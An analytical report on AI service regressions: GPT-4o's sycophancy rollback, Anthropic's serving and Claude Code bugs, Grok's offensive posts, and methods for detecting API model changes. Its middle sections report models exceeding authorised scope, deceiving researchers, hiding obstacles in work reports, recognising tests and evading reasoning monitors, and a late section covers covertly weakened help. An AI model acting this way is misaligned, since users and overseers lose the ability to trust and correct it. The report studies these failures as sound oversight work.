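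OpenAI changed the prompt first because it could do so without replacing the weights on every server. But the tendency to flatter was in those weights, so new instructions could reduce it but not remove it. OpenAI says the prompt change reduced much of the negative impact, and Willison describes it as a temporary fix.

The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The company does not describe the steps, but capacity was probably a constraint. A server can't answer users while it is loading a different model. If an operator can spare 5% of its servers at a time, and each batch takes an hour to reload and check, replacing the model everywhere takes 20 hours. The operator also has to make sure each version runs with a suitable prompt, since instructions written to curb the newer model's flattery could make the older model too blunt.

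Rolling forward would probably have taken even longer, because on May 2, four days after the rollback began, OpenAI had only an "early assessment" of what had gone wrong. But the rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements in how the model used memory or recent data. Some people still wanted the restored GPT-4o when OpenAI later retired it.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to:

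- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- give expert testers' impressions more weight in the final decision
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI has since published more evaluations of behaviour. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance, which had not been part of the release process in April. (A *system card* is a developer's description of a model's safety tests.) By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had separate sections on whether the model deceives users and whether it obeys restrictions. A bad result in a published evaluation will not necessarily stop a release, but a few weeks later OpenAI did cancel a release.

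### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

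*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The new version was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made the two failures more dangerous together. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy one folder, and it also deletes files in another. Unless the agent reports the deletion, the user may not find out until it is too late to recover the files.

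When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the live product, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. It is unclear whether this was one of the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on.

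A model that oversteps 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests without a failure, so a score of 0% does not prove that a model never oversteps. A developer also needs to give the old and new models the same test before calling a worse score a regression. On September 22, six days before the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It added GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated evaluations, which gave later models a fair baseline.

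The cancellation supports OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. In spring 2025 the company used its deception evaluations mainly to track progress, but this time a bad result helped stop a major release, even though OpenAI expected the model to be more capable.

However, the cancellation did not test the harder part of the 2025 promise. To hold back the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to overrule good evaluation results because its testers had doubts. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the evaluations showed a regression, so OpenAI only had to act on its own metrics. Holding back a model with good scores because testers distrusted it would be stronger evidence that OpenAI is keeping the promise, although outsiders might never hear of such a decision.

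OpenAI was also under pressure when it cancelled the release. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's test models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in the year. The cancellation coincided with an apology for how OpenAI had responded to AI breaches of Australian government systems, according to *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026). OpenAI would therefore have struggled to defend releasing a model that was worse at staying within its authorised scope. The decision may still have been right, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would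 act without public scrutiny.

### What was different about GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a brief summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI still released other GPT-6.1 models. Its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models and links to a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. That card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), is dated October 26 and includes evaluations of whether Terra respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Releasing these models was consistent with cancelling Astra if they passed the tests Astra had failed.

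OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a sceptical review of the card, reproduces its safety overview. OpenAI found that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that involve working as an agent. This is the clearest difference from GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on two important agent tests. OpenAI also applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

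GPT-6.2 Astra also had regressions. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles in reports on their work. For example, a model might report that it had finished a program without mentioning that it could not run one of the tests. This resembles the reporting failure that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, although the two findings may come from different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception", apparently about this behaviour. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules, and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers a partial fix.

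OpenAI therefore does not treat every regression as a reason to cancel a release. That is reasonable, since a new model will almost always do worse than the old one on something. But the safety overview does not state how large a regression in honest reporting would stop a launch. It also does not compare GPT-6.2 Astra with the cancelled model, so readers can't tell from it how much the reporting problem had improved.

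Mowshowitz also expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and argues that a newer model may therefore be less safe than an older one with the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, so its scores may overstate how well it behaves once deployed. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

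The same doubt applies to the baseline model, GPT-6 Astra, whose 0% score for exceeding its scope may be too low. When it came out, Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that its awareness of being evaluated had raised concerns that it was only pretending to behave well. The evidence does not show that either model faked its results, and Mowshowitz accepts that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions.

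If evaluation awareness does improve scores, blocking models that fail tests could lead OpenAI to select models partly for their ability to recognise tests, much as it had rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing the people who rated it. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no test would pass tests that an openly misbehaving model would fail. Checking how a model behaves in real work, where it has less reason to suspect a test, would reduce this risk.

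## Claude in 2025 and 2026: worse answers from unchanged models

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the old weights. Anthropic could not fix its Claude models that way when users complained of worse answers in 2025 and again in 2026, because the weights had not changed. The faults were in the serving stack in August and September 2025, and in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026.

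In 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, and that "we don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (reproduced by Willison). This may have been true at the time, but the software later changed.

### Misrouted requests and stray Thai characters

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It wants users to get equally good answers from all three, so engineers have to check each change to the serving stack on every platform. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that got past those checks.

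On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version, which could take in a million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) at once. Short requests got worse answers on these servers, though the postmortem does not explain why. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests.

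The harm was uneven. If a user's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually did too, so one programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud were much less exposed, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and those on Google's cloud were hardly affected.

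On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some of the code Claude wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight, until Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2.

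Some outsiders blamed the variety of chips. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility was worth the slower development and the harm to customers. The evidence that the variety was to blame is mixed. Two of the three faults occurred only on TPUs, but the routing error, which lasted longest, involved two kinds of server setup, not two kinds of chip.

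### How the likeliest word disappeared

The remaining fault of 2025 was a compiler error that sometimes removed the best next word from consideration. Claude writes one token at a time, and for each position it calculates a probability for every possible token. To avoid nonsense, the serving software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their probabilities reach a combined limit, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws one of these at random according to their probabilities. This is called *top-p sampling*.

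Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%. If the software loses "Paris" before it draws the next word, it chooses from candidates that together had only 3%. The answer will be odd or wrong, even though the weights produced the right probabilities.

Finding the most likely tokens is hard on TPUs partly because the model is too big for one chip. Anthropic spreads it over dozens, so each chip holds only some of the probabilities. Numerical precision is another difficulty. The model calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for more precise 32-bit numbers. By default, the *compiler*, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may therefore carry out some steps in 32 bits to save time.

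Two steps of one calculation can then rank different tokens first. In a simplified example with invented numbers, one step works in 32 bits and records the highest probability as 0.4008. A later step works in 16 bits and keeps only tokens that reach the recorded maximum. The 16-bit format rounds 0.4008 to about 0.4004, so the most likely token falls below that maximum and the step discards it.

Anthropic first saw a symptom of this kind in December 2024. Its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, was zero. At zero, the software should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the compiler's precision setting, using a small test program added to the code on August 11. On August 26 (elsewhere the postmortem gives August 25), they released a rewrite of the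 sampling code that removed the precision mismatch. They also removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, which began to affect users once the workaround was removed. The software used a shortcut called *approximate top-k*, which quickly finds a set number of the most likely tokens. The shortcut may make mistakes among the least likely of these, where they hardly matter. But the compiler's version sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together).

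The bug was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time. The test code gave the right result on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic rolled back the new sampling code for Haiku 3.5, a small model, on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that complaints about that model fitted the same pattern. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. The rollbacks worked because the old code still contained the workaround. Anthropic later switched to an exact top-k calculation, which was no longer as slow as it had once been, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

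Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by the apparent absence of *unit tests*, small automatic checks on single pieces of code, and by Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations. The criticism is partly fair, because a test that compared the shortcut's results with an exact sort would have checked directly for this error. But to catch the error, the test would have had to run on TPUs, at an affected batch size and with the right neighbouring operations, so a simple version could easily have passed despite the error.

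### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code began to build up in March 2026. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected two related products, but not programs that called the same models directly.

The first change was to *effort*, a setting for how long Claude reasons before it answers. In February, Anthropic set the default for its new Opus 4.6 model to high, but some users found that Claude thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks but was much faster, so on March 4 the company made medium the default and announced this in a message inside the program.

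Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded by adding a startup notice and an on-screen selector to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. One programmer on the forum Hacker News hadn't known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and estimated having lost a day's work to it. On April 7 Anthropic restored the higher default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Its tests had detected the drop in quality in this case, but the company had misjudged how much it would matter to users, few of whom ever change a default.

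On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save time and money on idle conversations. With each new message, Claude Code sends the servers the whole conversation, including Claude's earlier reasoning. The servers cache a processed copy so that they don't have to start from the beginning. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity, and a user who returns after that has to pay for processing everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on an extreme case, in which someone returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

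Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared.

Suppose Claude has decided to leave a settings file alone because another program depends on it. The conversation still shows which files Claude edited, but the reason for leaving this one alone has been deleted, so Claude may edit it a few turns later. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also meant that the conversation no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process it again each time. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. It fixed the bug on April 10.

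The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A tool call is a step such as opening a file or running a program. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, which may be why the word limit hurt performance.

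Because the prompt and the new model arrived on the same day, a user who got worse results on April 17 could not tell which was responsible. The limit also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had written it for Opus 4.7.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users suspected Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. All three changes were supposed to reduce the amount of text the models had to read or write. That fits both explanations, because less text saves computing power and also means shorter waits and lower usage for customers. The caching bug itself can't have been a deliberate saving, since it made the servers do more work.

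### What discarded reasoning can cost

Anthropic did not publish a figure for the harm done by the caching bug, but an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that losing earlier reasoning can matter a great deal. The model did surprisingly badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness.

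After each move, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of dropping its oldest messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports the gain from the two settings together, so the share due to retained reasoning is unknown.

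OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize now publishes both results. François Chollet, one of its leaders, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

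The GPT-6 Astra results are also relevant to Claude Code's lower effort setting. With the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 54.8% at high effort. With its reasoning retained, it scored more than 98% at both. The gap may have closed partly because scores can't exceed 100%, but a model that keeps losing its reasoning also has to redo it, so lowering its effort does more harm. From March 26 to April 7, 2026, some Claude Code users had both lower effort and lost reasoning. If Claude responds like GPT-6 Astra, the combination may have done more harm than you would expect from adding their separate effects.

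### Why detection took weeks

Anthropic notices quickly when a fault produces error messages. On September 22, 2026, requests to several Claude models began to fail at 00:50 UTC. Anthropic posted a public notice seven minutes later, and the incident lasted 80 minutes, according to its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The faults that only made answers worse lasted much longer.

| Fault | Days until the first fix | What Anthropic did first |
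|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 30 | Corrected the routing code |
| Corrupted output | 8 | Rolled back |
| Dropped likeliest token | 9 (Haiku 3.5), 17 (Opus 3) | Rolled back |
| Lower default effort | 34 | Restored the old default |
| Discarded reasoning | 15 | Released a corrected version |
| Length limit | 4 | Restored the old prompt |

The figures are minimums. The corrected routing code reached all of Anthropic's own service on September 16 and Amazon's on September 18. Yet Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), had listed the routing fault as resolved on September 9.

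Complaints were the earliest signal in both years, but Anthropic writes in both postmortems that it could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. This was harder in 2025 because the service had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

The complaints contradicted each other because the faults overlapped, and each affected different models, users or platforms on different dates. As a result, the decline seemed vague and random. Overlap also makes a successful repair look like a failure. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, people with the caching bug would have noticed little improvement and could reasonably have concluded that effort had never been the problem.

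The evaluations were not sensitive enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a program, Claude may run it, see the error and correct it, and the benchmark then records a success. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average. If misrouting cut the share of good answers from 60% to 40% among affected requests, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall share would fall by only 0.16 points. By the formula for canary sizes, an operator would need about 735,000 rated answers to detect that. In the worst hour, with 16% affected, the operator would need about 1,800. Comparing the long-context servers directly with the others would take only about 50 at any time.

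Engineers also had trouble seeing the bad answers, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its staff may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect customers, but in 2025 they kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Asking users to send in conversations is a reasonable way around this, and Anthropic thanked those who did in both postmortems.

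In 2026, many Anthropic staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features rather than the public version. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

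Anthropic described idle sessions as a "corner case". Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions that had been open for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time in these than in new ones. Tests based on how staff imagine the product is used can easily miss how some customers work every day.

Another obstacle was that Anthropic already had a plausible explanation. In early April, Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, answered a customer's detailed analysis of Claude Code's decline. He pointed to the medium effort setting and *adaptive thinking*, introduced in February, which lets the model decide how long to reason. He did not mention the caching bug, which was live at the time. Nolan reports that customers felt the company was blaming them, and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

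The postmortem may also be incomplete. In another exchange, Cherny read five conversations submitted by a user and found that all had run at high effort. On the turns where Claude had made up facts, such as a software version number, it had not reasoned at all. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not list as a cause. Five conversations from one person are weak evidence, but they show why an operator should keep looking after finding a fault that fits most of the complaints.

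### Old instructions in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a fault in the software around its model in July 2025 and found it within a day. Its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, began to post antisemitic comments and praise Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update brought back a set of old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

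The failure was easier to detect than Claude's because Grok's replies were public and plainly offensive, so nobody needed a statistical test or had to work around privacy rules. Leftover code contributed to both failures. xAI had kept instructions it no longer wanted, and an update revived them. Anthropic deleted a workaround that it turned out to need.

Upstream code may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). The foundation model is the trained model underneath the chatbot. Both explanations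 could be right, because the effect of an instruction depends on the model's weights. xAI could have distinguished between them by running the same weights on the same posts with and without the old instructions. If Grok still wrote offensive replies without those instructions, removing the code would not have been enough.

### The promises of 2025 and the faults of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations that could distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its public systems and to build tools for investigating users' reports faster without weakening their privacy. It had already added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Even so, the harness changes reached users six months later.

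| Fault in 2026 | Promise most likely to catch it | What the check would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | None | A better judgement of what users would accept, since tests had already shown a small loss |
| Discarded reasoning | Evaluations on public systems | A test that ran through Claude Code and left a session idle for over an hour |
| Length limit | More sensitive evaluations | The broader set of tests, run before release |

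The length limit was the clearest missed opportunity, because Anthropic had an evaluation that could reveal the drop but ran it only after customers had complained. The caching bug is weaker evidence against the 2025 plan, which was designed for faults in the serving stack. An evaluation that sent questions straight to the servers would have found nothing wrong, because the servers were correctly processing the requests Claude Code sent.

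The plan may have helped with the kind of problem it was meant for. In 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers and the direct interface were unaffected, which it couldn't do the previous August. The postmortem doesn't attribute this to the new evaluations, so the connection is only probable. It is harder to argue that the better tools for investigating complaints helped, because reports began in early March and the company didn't reverse the effort setting or find the caching bug until April.

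The promises of April 2026 are closer to the faults that prompted them. Anthropic said that it would:

- have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of single lines
- restrict instructions written for one model to that model
- give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code
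- add soak periods, gradual rollouts and broader evaluations for any change that might make Claude less intelligent

The promised prompt tests would very probably have stopped the length limit. A gradual rollout alone might not have, since a three-point drop in user ratings can take weeks to detect in a small canary. Having staff use the public version would have been a less reliable way to catch the caching bug, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions.

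The evidence for the code reviewer is encouraging but comes from hindsight. Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and the related files, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, and by then knew which change to show it.

Anthropic could also have monitored the cache. The bug forced the servers to process the conversation again on almost every turn, and an operator can count those repeats without judging the quality of the answers. If engineers had released the change to a tenth of users and compared their resumed sessions with everyone else's, the extra processing would probably have been obvious within hours.

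It is less certain that anyone would have run that comparison. The promised soak periods and gradual rollouts cover changes that "could trade off against intelligence", and somebody has to decide which changes those are. The effort setting and the length limit clearly qualify. Engineers could easily have decided that the caching and load-balancing changes did not. The caching change was supposed to save some processing after an idle hour without otherwise affecting Claude's reasoning, and the load-balancing change of August 29, 2025 was routine.

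## Testing a hosted model from outside

Anthropic's engineers could inspect their servers and code to find out why Claude's answers had got worse, but customers can't. Many customers rent a model through an *API*, an interface that lets their own programs send it requests, and see only its answers. They have to work out from those answers whether the supplier has changed something and whether the change matters.

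### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks, including maths, programming and medical exam questions. In one task, the models had to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. In another maths task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 35%.

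The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The study's figures partly support this. Half the numbers tested were prime, but the June version of GPT-4 called nearly 99% of them composite (not prime), so it was right about half the time. It would have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and nearly 100% on a test of only composites. It had also stopped writing out its working in response to the old instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. A differently worded instruction might still have produced the working.

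GPT-3.5's improvement also came partly from a change in how it typically answered. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the correct conclusion that the number was prime, but the researchers scored the initial "No" as its answer.

The distinction matters less to a customer whose program depends on the old behaviour. In June, both models made more formatting mistakes in their code. A program that runs the code directly will fail on a stray formatting mark, even if the code around it is correct.

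OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different, so the study is not evidence of a secret change. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT the same benchmark questions every month, and some of them every day, to look for changes between labelled versions. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts *ChatLog* found were below 5%.

### Comparing a service with the original weights

*Model equality testing* uses the full text of a model's answers, most of which is ignored by a benchmark that only marks them right or wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies rent out these models, and some alter them to save money, for example by *quantising* them (storing the weights with fewer digits).

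The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The researchers used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the original weights and ten from the service, using the same settings.
3. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token.
4. Add the average similarity within the original's answers to the average similarity within the service's answers, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets.

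If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be as alike as answers from the same set, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the original match at 12 positions on average, two from the service match at 14, and a pair with one answer from each matches at 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10, or 6. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the service is probably running something different.

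With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised or watermarked models (watermarking adjusts a model so that others can later recognise its text). Its power was much lower when the only difference was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. It also detected extra training on code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code.

In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 *endpoints*, each a model offered by a particular company. Eleven differed from Meta's weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share their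 results with any supplier before publication.

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't download the weights of the companies' main models, so they can compare a service only with its own earlier answers. This won't expose a model that was weak from the start. Resellers are easier to check because the official service can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave measurably different answers from OpenAI's. Finding no difference would have been weaker evidence, because the test covers only the answers the auditor collects.

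### Cheaper alarms

A $1 audit becomes expensive when it is repeated every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) calculates that hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $146 a year with model equality testing and $332 a year with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

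The researchers' own method, which costs $0.14 a year, uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some services return with the answer. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages over many requests.

In a sensitivity test on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method distinguished altered models from unaltered copies with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the algebra benchmark and 0.670 for model equality testing.

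The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the study's average rate, they would have expected about six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable for API customers in 2025, but it does not cover ChatGPT or later models.

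Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. The tester searches for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the reply. Tiny rounding differences then decide which word the model chooses, so the reply varies between requests even at temperature zero. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then chooses the same word every time.

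The researchers send five such prompts three times each. Three identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model with an even tie gives them a quarter of the time. It does so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. Hourly monitoring costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for the closest rival method that also needs only the text of the replies. Over 23 days, 8 of the 53 endpoints they monitored changed. The study covered mainly cheap models, and the method fails when a service hides the start of the model's reasoning.

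### Why a change may not be a decline

These alarms react to any lasting difference, including a repair. One of the 37 suspected changes probably affected only how the service converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Larger differences are a moderate sign of trouble. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, the statistical distance between two services accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Some pairs produced very different outputs but were equally inaccurate, because incorrect programs can differ widely from one another.

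A service can also get worse without setting off an alarm. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of including at least one affected request. A test that calls the model directly would have missed Claude Code's caching bug.

The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run an expensive one. If a cheap test indicates that the model has changed, the customer can test the model on a set of real tasks and compare its results with those from before the change.

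### Three disputes in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. According to one paragraph of the card, the model would give deliberately weaker help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. In the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), these limits "will not be visible to the user". The methods included modifying the user's prompt and steering the model's internal calculations, according to the passage reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On other restricted subjects, such as hacking and biology, users saw a notice and got an answer from an older model.

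Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Researchers still objected strongly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Researchers who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they may trust a weakened answer and abandon a good idea because Claude's version of it failed.

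Anthropic apologised within about a day and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated June 11. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them. It said it had chosen hidden ones because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner.

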